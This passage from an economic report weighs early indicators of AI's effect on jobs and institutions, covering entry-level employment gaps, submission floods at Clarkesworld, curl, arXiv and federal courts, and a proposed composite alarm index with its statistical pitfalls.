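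Tucker also estimated that unexpected changes in interest rates accounted for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025. Highly exposed industries were not especially sensitive to such changes, and interest rates could not explain the sudden drop in hiring. Like the Stanford study, however, Tucker's found some signs that trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

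An immediate drop is also hard to attribute to AI. In December 2022 ChatGPT was a few weeks old and often unreliable, and hardly any employer could have used it to replace a junior employee. Some managers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but nobody has shown that many did. The Swedish study and Stanford's estimates with firm controls date the start of the drop to 2024. If AI were the main cause throughout, studies should agree more closely about when its effects began.

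### How much of the gap to attribute to AI

The indicator only partly passes the attribution test. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain much of what happened before 2024, but they don't explain the year to June 2026 well, because the gap was still growing. AI is the most plausible single cause for that period, mainly because the losses are concentrated where AI is used to automate work, and older workers are largely unaffected. But the estimates shrink so much after controlling for education that 19% is closer to an upper limit for AI's effect than to a best guess.

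An experiment would provide better evidence than more controls. Chandar suggests that an AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms, and researchers could then compare those firms' hiring of young people with other firms'. Most large firms already use AI, so the discount would have to be on something newer, such as agents that complete whole projects.

Even if AI caused the gap, someone using it to predict broad disruption would have to watch whether it spreads to older workers. Lodefalk and colleagues think this has begun in Sweden, where employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 4.9% lower by early 2025. But people whom employers didn't hire at 24 are still missing from the workforce at 27, so a gap among workers in their late twenties would appear even if employers treated that age group as before. A gap among workers over 40 would be a much better warning,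 because ageing can't produce one until about 2038, when people who were 25 at ChatGPT's release turn 41.

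## Institutions that accept open submissions

Broad disruption includes changes in how institutions work, and AI has caused some of these without a clear effect on employment. Magazines, software projects, scientific archives and courts accept text from almost anyone but have few people to read it. Until recently, the effort of writing something plausible kept most people from submitting anything. AI has removed much of that effort, but someone still has to read and judge each submission.

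### Longer queues and weaker signals

Submitting a piece is worthwhile when the value of acceptance, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the cost of writing. The American science fiction magazine Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word, according to Willison (2023), so a 5,000-word story earns $600. Someone who writes only for money and values the time it takes at $400 needs a two-in-three chance of acceptance to break even. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, a chance of one in a thousand is enough.

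The extra submissions join a queue. In a simple model with one reader, who can check μ submissions a week while λ arrive at random, the average time to a decision is

1 / (μ − λ) weeks.

If a reader can check 100 submissions a week, a decision takes about eight hours when 80 arrive and a day and a half when 95 arrive. Above 100, the backlog keeps growing. Because delays stay short until the reader is almost at capacity, they give late warning of a rise in submissions.

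Good writing also stops being evidence of effort once AI can produce it. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are well suited to a job. Before AI, 16 of them write a tailored letter, and so do 16 of the other 80. Half of the tailored letters come from suitable applicants, so the letters help the employer choose. If AI lets all 100 write one, only 20% of the letters come from suitable applicants, and choosing by tailored letter is no better than choosing at random.

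In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found this effect on Freelancer.com. Before language models arrived, employers were willing to pay more for applicants with tailored cover letters, but afterwards they were not. In a simulation where letters conveyed nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. AI could therefore make it harder for good beginners to get hired even if it does none of their work, because they have no track record to show instead.

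### Clarkesworld

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions on February 20, 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Its founder, Neil Clarke, says in Fox Business' *AI take-over* that it had closed only for software or server updates in the previous ten years. Clarke told NPR Illinois in *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023) that by noon that day it had received 700 legitimate submissions and 500 machine-written ones. He expected twice the usual number by the end of the month.

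The closure was temporary, and later accounts exaggerate how much submissions increased. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) says submissions had reached five times their usual level, which doesn't match Clarke's figures.

Clarkesworld had some warning of the surge in AI-written stories. Fast Company Middle East (2023) reports that the magazine banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarised or AI-written stories before October 2022, then 50 in December and almost 120 in January. Its editor, Neil Clarke, found that magazines that were always open and paid well received far more of these stories than others, because websites about making money from writing sent people to them. Someone who tracked only magazines with short submission windows could have missed the surge.

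### curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations and a small team of maintainers. The project used to pay a bounty for reports of security flaws, and in 2025 it received a growing number of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. LWN describes how its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried to stop them. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. On February 1, 2026, the project ended the bounty.

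The junk reports stopped, but the total number of reports kept growing. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that almost all of them involved AI. The maintainers were confirming 15–16% of reports as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. By late May, according to *The pressure*, the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

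In 2025, the low share of valid reports was a good warning sign. In 2026, that share looked normal even though the maintainers were under more strain than ever. AI had become good enough to find real flaws, and each one needs a patch and a public advisory. A tracker therefore has to record both the number of submissions and the share that are valid.

The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while. Since October 26 they have handled all but the most serious reports in public, hoping that outsiders will help. In November, at the project's request, Anthropic scanned the code and sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. That rate is not fully comparable with the earlier 15–16%, because the project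 had since raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability.

### arXiv

arXiv is a free archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. HKUST Library quotes the reason, which was that AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research.

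The change did not affect ordinary research papers, and 404 Media corrected an article that suggested it did. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, but its computer science listing for October 2025 had 15,237 entries, so even 500 review articles would have been about 3% of the total.

The number of review articles on arXiv could fall without researchers writing fewer of them, because authors may post them elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invited Stanford authors to post theirs there instead.

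### People who sue without a lawyer

Courts cannot stop accepting cases for a month. For about two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended roughly 11% of US federal civil cases, not counting prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy found that the share was still 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases reached 41,490, 79% above the 2005–2022 average. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counts only plaintiffs without lawyers and puts their share at 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

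The increase was mostly in civil rights, consumer credit, foreclosure and similar cases, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. The number of patent cases and others that need sustained expertise hardly changed, so they provide a comparison series.

Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts is not convinced that AI brought these people to court. He points out in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that consumer debt and defaults have also risen, and that filings by people without lawyers increased around the Great Recession. That increase was only about 13% between 2007 and 2013. Debt could explain some of the new foreclosure and credit cases, but has no obvious connection to civil rights complaints.

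The new cases are also generating more work. By spring 2025, cases involving people without lawyers produced 158% more docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose 38%, which implies that the number of cases per court rose about 87%, since 1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58. Cases took no longer to resolve, but Congress fixes the number of judges, so delays could appear quickly if filings keep growing.

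Cohen-Sasson looked for complaints whose style resembled AI writing. These cited more legal authorities than other complaints by people without lawyers, yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The comparison may overstate the gap because it includes only finished cases, and AI-style complaints are probably newer on average. A recent case can be in the data only if it ended quickly, often by dismissal. Shah and Levy followed every case for 180 days and found that dismissals had risen only from about 60% to 63% of resolved cases. Neither study found that people without lawyers had become more likely to win.

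### When better detection looks like a growing problem

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually citations of cases that do not exist. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, give its size at other dates:

| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
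|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 | |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.4 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total number of decisions tripled in less than ten months, but the rate of new additions was no higher at the end than at the beginning. A cumulative count always rises, so only the rate of additions can show whether a problem is getting worse.

A case enters the database only if a judge notices the invented citation and writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. Suppose lawyers and litigants file 1,000 documents with invented citations in one year, and judges write about 10% of them. The next year they file only 600, but judges check more carefully and write about 30%. The count of new cases rises from 100 to 180, although the number of such documents fell by 40%.

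The database also measures AI's mistakes rather than its use. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that look up real sources still invented material 17% to 33% of the time. If AI tools become more accurate, the database could grow more slowly even as more people use AI to write court documents.

Applying the same test to old and new documents avoids most of these problems. Shah and Levy ran one AI detector on 200 randomly chosen federal complaints, some of them by lawyers, from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Better detection can't explain the rise, because the detector was the same for every year. With only 200 complaints, the true figure for early 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%. The 18% may also be too low if newer models write text that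 is harder to detect.

### What a flood predicts

AI affects these institutions early, and most can change their rules within days. They can also attribute changes to AI better than an employer survey can, because they have the texts, although Clarke considered no detector reliable enough to screen stories. Their main weakness as indicators is that more work for readers doesn't imply job losses. Shah and Levy found that the number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed about the same, so there is no clear sign that people were replacing their lawyers with AI. In the short run, a flood of submissions could create jobs, and Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers.

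A flood of submissions at one institution may be a better guide to other institutions. Clarkesworld closed to submissions in early 2023, and the share of people without lawyers in federal court started to rise about a year later. But these cases are famous because a flood occurred, and nobody has counted the open institutions where none did. State courts are a useful test. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there because the rules are simpler and fees are usually lower.

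A fee can also end a flood of submissions without AI becoming less important. In the Clarkesworld example, a submission with a one in a thousand chance of acceptance is worth 60 cents on average, so a $1 fee would make it unprofitable, though it would also exclude some real writers. Fees work less well where the possible gain is large. Federal courts charge $405 to file a case, and the share of plaintiffs without lawyers who had this fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9% as filings surged, so most of the new plaintiffs were evidently willing to pay.

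Better AI screening could shorten queues too, but then AI would be doing more of the institution's work, not less. A tracker should therefore record how much of the screening AI does, along with four other series:

| Series | Why it is useful | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions per reviewer | Rises before delays do and needs no AI detector | Submissions can move to another institution |
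| Share rejected without full review | Shows whether weak submissions are increasing | Can look normal while good submissions overwhelm reviewers, as at curl |
| Median time to decision | Measures the effect on people who submit | Changes late, and recent figures omit undecided cases |
| New fees, identity checks or closures | Has a clear date and is hard to dispute | May reflect stricter enforcement of an old rule, as at arXiv |

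Submissions per reviewer is probably the best early measure, and some of the data already exist. arXiv publishes monthly listings, federal courts release case records, and curl's maintainers now label most vulnerability reports in public. A tracker could choose fifty such institutions in advance, including some that have had no trouble, and publish each quarter how many have added a restriction.

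## Comparing and combining the candidates

No candidate passes all five tests. The table rates each one as good, partial or poor, with the main reason.

| Candidate | AI arrives early | Adjusts fast | Data arrive fast | Attributable to AI | Carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Good: free phone app from 2010 | Partial: rates fell quickly, headcount took about ten years | Poor: annual, and mixed with interpreters | Good for the 2010s, partial since 2020 | Poor: other occupations did not follow after 2010 |
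| Illustration | Good: 22% of new Pixiv illustrations by November 2022 | Good: attention and uploads fell within six months | Poor: the best study took three years | Good: comics and closed stock-image subjects allow comparison | Poor: even comic artists largely escaped |
| Freelance platforms | Good: clients could use ChatGPT at once | Good: no severance | Partial: sites have live data but publish little | Partial: many orders would have ended anyway | Poor: employees did not lose work in the same order |
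| Share prices | Partial: they follow expected use | Good: within hours | Good: continuous | Poor: higher interest rates look the same | Poor: they measure profits, not jobs |
| Customer support | Good: Klarna's assistant handled most chats by 2024 | Good: high turnover makes layoffs unnecessary | Partial: three months late, estimated from profiles | Partial: simpler self-service also cuts calls | Partial: ordinary salaried work, but unusual turnover |
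| Software development | Good: most developers used AI by 2024 | Good: hiring fell within a year | Good: daily postings | Poor: the slump began before ChatGPT | Partial: salaried, but easy to check |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Good: chosen for exposure | Partial: the age group takes four years to adjust fully | Good: monthly payrolls | Partial: the gap halves after controlling for education | Partial: many occupations, but older workers have not followed |
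| Open-submission institutions | Good: within three months of ChatGPT | Good: new rules within days | Partial: scattered records | Good: the texts themselves are available | Partial: to other institutions, not to jobs |

As expected, no candidate rates as good on carrying over. Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because illustration has three good ones but is still a poor guide to office work. Young workers and customer support are the best choices for a warning about employment in general. Developer postings get more attention than either, probably because anyone can download them every day.

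### What each one can warn of

Illustration, translation rates and freelance orders can be a warning of lost commissions for others who sell work by the piece, such as copywriters and voice actors. They are much less useful to employees.

Payroll data on young workers can provide early evidence of a decline in entry-level jobs, which matters to students and universities even if total employment keeps growing, as it has in the Stanford sample. Data on developer hiring can serve the same purpose, since Copilot reduced recruitment without increasing departures.

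Customer support is the best sector for tracking work as it moves between countries, provided that someone also tracks the global total. A government that looks only at its own call centres could mistake offshoring for automation, or the reverse.

Rising submissions to magazines, courts and software projects can be an early sign that other institutions will soon have more to read. The useful response is to prepare fees, identity checks or extra reviewers rather than retraining schemes.

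### Where the expected order broke

The hypothesis was that tasks and prices change first, then job postings, hiring, headcount and national totals. Translation followed this order fairly well, and the firms in Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study matched its middle stages.

The step from hiring to headcount is almost guaranteed by arithmetic. Headcount this year is headcount last year plus hires minus departures, so if departures don't rise, a cut in hiring has to come first. Finding this order in several cases is therefore weak support for the hypothesis. The earlier steps could have turned out differently, and they often did:

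- Teamsters' pay seems to have risen before trucks replaced them, because young men stayed away.
- The stock-image marketplace charged the same for every image, so sales of images made without AI fell with no change in price.
- Freelance clients have no vacancies to withdraw and no staff to reduce. The number of orders is the first thing to change and also the last.
- Software postings collapsed when AI tools were weak and partly recovered as the tools improved.
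- Pay for young workers in exposed occupations has not fallen noticeably, although there are fewer of them.

Prices may fall first mainly where buyers renegotiate every order, as translation agencies do. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so in salaried work the first visible change is more likely to be in hiring. A tracker that counted a fall in hiring only if pay also fell would have missed the employment losses among young workers.

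### Whether wider change has followed

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million on that trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

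The 700,000 figure is a count, but the 1.5 million gap depends on extending the pre-pandemic trend for seven years. Assuming that white-collar jobs would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than before the pandemic lowers the expected total by about 1.1 million, which removes most of the gap. Slower growth is plausible because the US labour force shrank by a million in the past year. However, a shortage of workers would not explain why other employers added millions of jobs while white-collar employment fell. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

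They also say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". Official data are consistent with this. A wave of layoffs would have raised the number of people who had been unemployed for less than five weeks, but that number was 1.9 million in November, down 623,000 from a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

Unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November. Among graduates aged 25 and over, who hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. These figures are far from Anthropic's scenario, in which unemployment among the most exposed workers doubles to 6%.

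But unemployment can also fall because people stop looking for work. The share of adults in the labour force dropped from 62.5% to 61.8% over the year. If it had stayed at 62.5% and none of the extra people had found jobs, unemployment would have been about 5.1%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one economist who called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one, but notes that economists generally consider a shrinking workforce the wrong reason for unemployment to fall. The optimistic view has some support, since the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November. The people leaving therefore don't seem to be mainly frustrated jobseekers.

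AI may be adding factory jobs while it reduces office hiring, and a national total would show only the net effect. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Financial companies, which employ many people in occupations exposed to AI, have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025. Manufacturers have added 117,000 since December 2025, and Rainey credits AI investment with helping them.

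Productivity offers little evidence either way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* initially put growth in output per hour at 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised this to 2.4% on December 8. Growth since late 2019 has averaged 2.3% a year, above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

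Even a substantial effect on office work would be hard to see in these figures. White-collar workers are about a fifth of the employed. If AI saved 5% of their hours over two years, national productivity would rise by about half a percentage point a year. The latest revision to the figures alone was 0.3 points. Labour's share of output has fallen to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but it was declining long before ChatGPT.

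The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for a direct connection. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that its analysis of October 14 found no relationship between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The lab also asks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast, as one might expect from comparisons with computers and the internet. A standard measure of such change is

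½ Σ |*s*ᵢ(now) − *s*ᵢ(before)|,

where *s*ᵢ is occupation *i*'s share of employment. If three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of jobs to 45%, 30% and 25%, the measure is 5%, because 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. The lab found that shifts in the mix had not clearly tracked AI's arrival.

This result is evidence against broad disruption so far, but not against the early signals. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in Stanford's payroll sample. Even if all of them worked in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would be only 1.4% of total employment, which could easily go undetected in a national comparison.

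Studies of new graduates disagree more directly. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that for graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking made the unemployment rate almost two points higher, but this broader rate didn't show a significant increase either.

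Earnings by subject seem more useful as an early signal than graduate unemployment. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't record the lost pay. An average over all graduates can also hide losses in the most exposed subjects.

One official count comes closer to showing job losses across a range of occupations. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the government had identified as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. These occupations had about 10 million jobs, so they lost about 20,000 and ended up with about 100,000 fewer than if they had grown as fast as total employment. The word "heavy" in the title fits some of the occupations, such as customer service, better than the whole group.

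White-collar employment has weakened, which is consistent with the early signals, but the weakness doesn't amount to broad disruption. The same slowdown in hiring could have produced much of both the weakness and the signals.

### What existing monitors add

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) combine three monitors. The Canaries Dashboard updates the payroll figures on young workers every month. The Adoption Monitor collects surveys of AI use by people and firms. The Transformation Tracker checks 12 national data series for signs of explosive growth, in which machines replace labour so well that investment alone can drive the economy. In May 2026, seven of the 12 series showed no evidence of such growth, three showed mild evidence and two strong evidence.

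The dashboard's main advantage is that it can show whether losses are spreading. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown by 1.1% a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. The lab also sees weak signs of the young workers' pattern among workers up to age 34, though ageing alone could explain them.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's breakdown by sex shows why the comparison group needs to be tracked too. Employment of young women in the least exposed fifth of occupations had grown by 1.3% a year since ChatGPT's release, but it fell by 3.6% in the latest year. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was also falling faster than before, but because both groups were shrinking, the gap between them widened by less than two points that year. Someone looking only at the gap would have thought that conditions were improving.

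The dashboard will also lose its pre-ChatGPT baseline by the end of 2027 unless the lab changes its method. It includes only firms with five years of continuous records, and the five-year window moves forward each month, so by then the window will start after ChatGPT's release.

The Transformation Tracker's strong ratings are less alarming than they sound. The tracker gives one to capital's share of income because that share keeps rising, but the rise began decades before generative AI. Strong ratings would be more informative if they required a series to depart from its earlier trend.

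Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory developed a measure of AI use called observed exposure (Anthropic, 2026). It identifies tasks that language models could speed up in theory and that people actually use Claude for. It could show AI moving into a new occupation before employment there changes. Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* notes that the researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. The measure covers only Claude use, so a rise among accountants could mean that more of them use AI or only that some have switched to Claude from other AI products.

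In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its own list, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. According to TechInformed, the list combines three theoretical measures with records of activity from Claude and Microsoft Copilot, then sorts occupations into four groups, with 206 in the highest. The groups rank occupations relative to each other, so if AI became twice as capable at every task, no occupation would need to change group.

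The BLS stresses that its categories are not forecasts. Customer service and web development are both in the highest group, but the BLS expects customer service employment to fall by 5% by 2035 and web development employment to grow by almost 4%. The list is most useful as an advance public record of which occupations to compare.

Such a record matters because results depend on the measure. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) tried five measures of exposure. According to Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, three of them showed no difference in unemployment between more and less exposed workers, and two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. If five unrelated measures each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Noahpinion also points out that some group of workers always does a little worse than the rest, so there should be a reason to call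 a particular group a canary before looking at the results.

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) includes the number of job postings per hire, which helps detect adverts that don't lead to hires. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI tools could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, about five times the 2.2% in computing and technology, where adoption is most visible. They compare their index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where damage could occur but not when.

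These monitors share some of their data. Stanford and the BLS both use Anthropic's records, and Anthropic's measure starts from the same Eloundou scores that Stanford uses to group occupations. If all three point to the same occupation, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### A small composite index

An index of AI disruption could use four series, one for each way AI seems to be changing work and institutions. Each has its own comparison series.

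| What it detects | Series | Comparison | Alarm if, over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost commissions | Freelance posts for writing, translation and illustration | Posts for manual work on the same site | Posts fall 15% relative to the comparison |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Employment at ages 22–25 in highly exposed occupations | The same ages in less exposed occupations with a similar share of graduates | The gap widens by 5 points |
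| Salaried work disappearing, not moving abroad | Call-centre headcount worldwide | Other office jobs in the same countries | Headcount falls 3% relative to the comparison |
| Overloaded institutions | Submissions per reviewer at 50 institutions chosen in advance | Submissions that need more than writing, such as patent cases | Relative growth of 25% at half of the institutions |

The thresholds are judgments, but they have a rough basis. In the earlier model of a four-year age group, a lasting 20% cut in hiring widens the gap by 5 points a year. The Stanford gap grew from 15% to 19% in the eleven months to June 2026, which would have fallen just short of triggering an alarm, even before any adjustment for education. Using 12-month changes prevents an old loss from keeping the alarm on forever, and if the gap levels off and then widens again, something new has happened.

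The index would signal an alarm when at least three of its four series do so within the same six months. As with the Conference Board's diffusion index, a very large fall in one series couldn't trigger it alone. US and Philippine call-centre figures would appear next to the worldwide total to show whether jobs had moved between countries.

Developer postings are left out because they would mostly duplicate the entry-level series and are more vulnerable to changes in how employers advertise. Share prices are also left out because they can rise when a company replaces its staff.

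The index also needs an outcome to predict. This could be that, within two years of an alarm, employment of workers over 40 in highly exposed occupations falls by 5% relative to those in less exposed occupations, in at least half of the major industries. Older workers suit this test because the index doesn't include them, and a freeze on hiring beginners won't affect their numbers for many years. If no such fall occurs within the two years, the alarm counts as false.

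Whoever runs the index should drop a series if:

1. its owner changes the method and doesn't publish at least 12 months of figures under both methods;
2. AI use in the comparison group rises above a level fixed in advance, so that it is no longer a fair comparison; or
3. the series gives two alarms that the outcome doesn't follow.

The third rule could make the index look better than it is, because the series that survive it will have good records. The index's published record should therefore keep the false alarms of dropped series. A replacement series should start with no record, even if it would have predicted the past perfectly.

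Data from before December 2026 can't test this design, because the series were chosen partly using those data. The first two components also depend on data that companies own. Freelance sites would have to publish counts of posts by category, and a payroll company would have to keep its sample stable.

### When three signals count as one

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of broad disruption within two years, or odds of 1 to 9. When a signal appears, it multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. For example, a signal that appears before 60% of disruptions and in 20% of quiet periods triples the odds.

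If three such signals appear and are independent, given either outcome, the new odds are

(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3,

or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. But suppose that a rise in interest rates reduced freelance orders, entry-level hiring and call-centre recruitment together. After the first signal, the other two add no information, because they would have appeared anyway. The odds are

(1/9) × 3 = 1/3,

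or 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The same three alarms can thus mean that disruption is likely or that it is still unlikely.

Real cases will usually fall in between. If the second and third signals each raise the odds by only 50% once the first is known, the probability is 43%.

Requiring alarms from three of the four series protects much less against false alarms if the series share a cause. Suppose each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given half-year. If they are independent, at least three will give false alarms in the same half-year about once in 2,000 half-years. If instead a credit squeeze occurs in one half-year out of twenty and always triggers all four, the index will be wrong about a hundred times as often.

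The index's operators can check for this much as the Swedish researchers did, by examining the eight months between the Federal Reserve's first rate rise in March 2022 and ChatGPT's release. If the gaps in two series both widened during those months, the comparison groups did not fully remove the effect of interest rates, and the two series should count as one signal whenever rates are rising. Eight months is a short test period, and the test doesn't detect other shared causes, such as a change in trade rules or a trend among executives of announcing AI savings.

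### What the index would miss

Comparison series make the index less sensitive to recessions, but also to an AI shock that affects most occupations. Suppose a new system lets employers cut staff in almost every occupation within six months, and employment falls by 12% in highly exposed occupations and 10% in the others. The gap between the two groups widens by only about two points, so the entry-level series doesn't trigger an alarm even though more than a tenth of all jobs have disappeared.

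Any sector indicator can give a warning only if AI disrupts some sectors before others. If firms gave the same AI agent to their accountants, lawyers and support staff on the same day and adjusted at once, even monthly data would arrive too late. Official projections would not help either, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts them for new technologies only where the evidence is convincing, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

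The index would also miss losses in work that AI reaches through robots and new jobs at start-ups. It can't give a probability of disruption until it has a record of alarms and outcomes, and the odds in the example above are only illustrations.

Publishing the raw series and new claims for unemployment insurance alongside the gaps would partly guard against an abrupt change. Claims cover most of the economy and are published weekly. An alarm based on them could not distinguish the effects of AI from an ordinary recession, and it would come after layoffs had started. It would still reach a government months before the annual occupational figures, soon enough to begin paying people who had lost their jobs.
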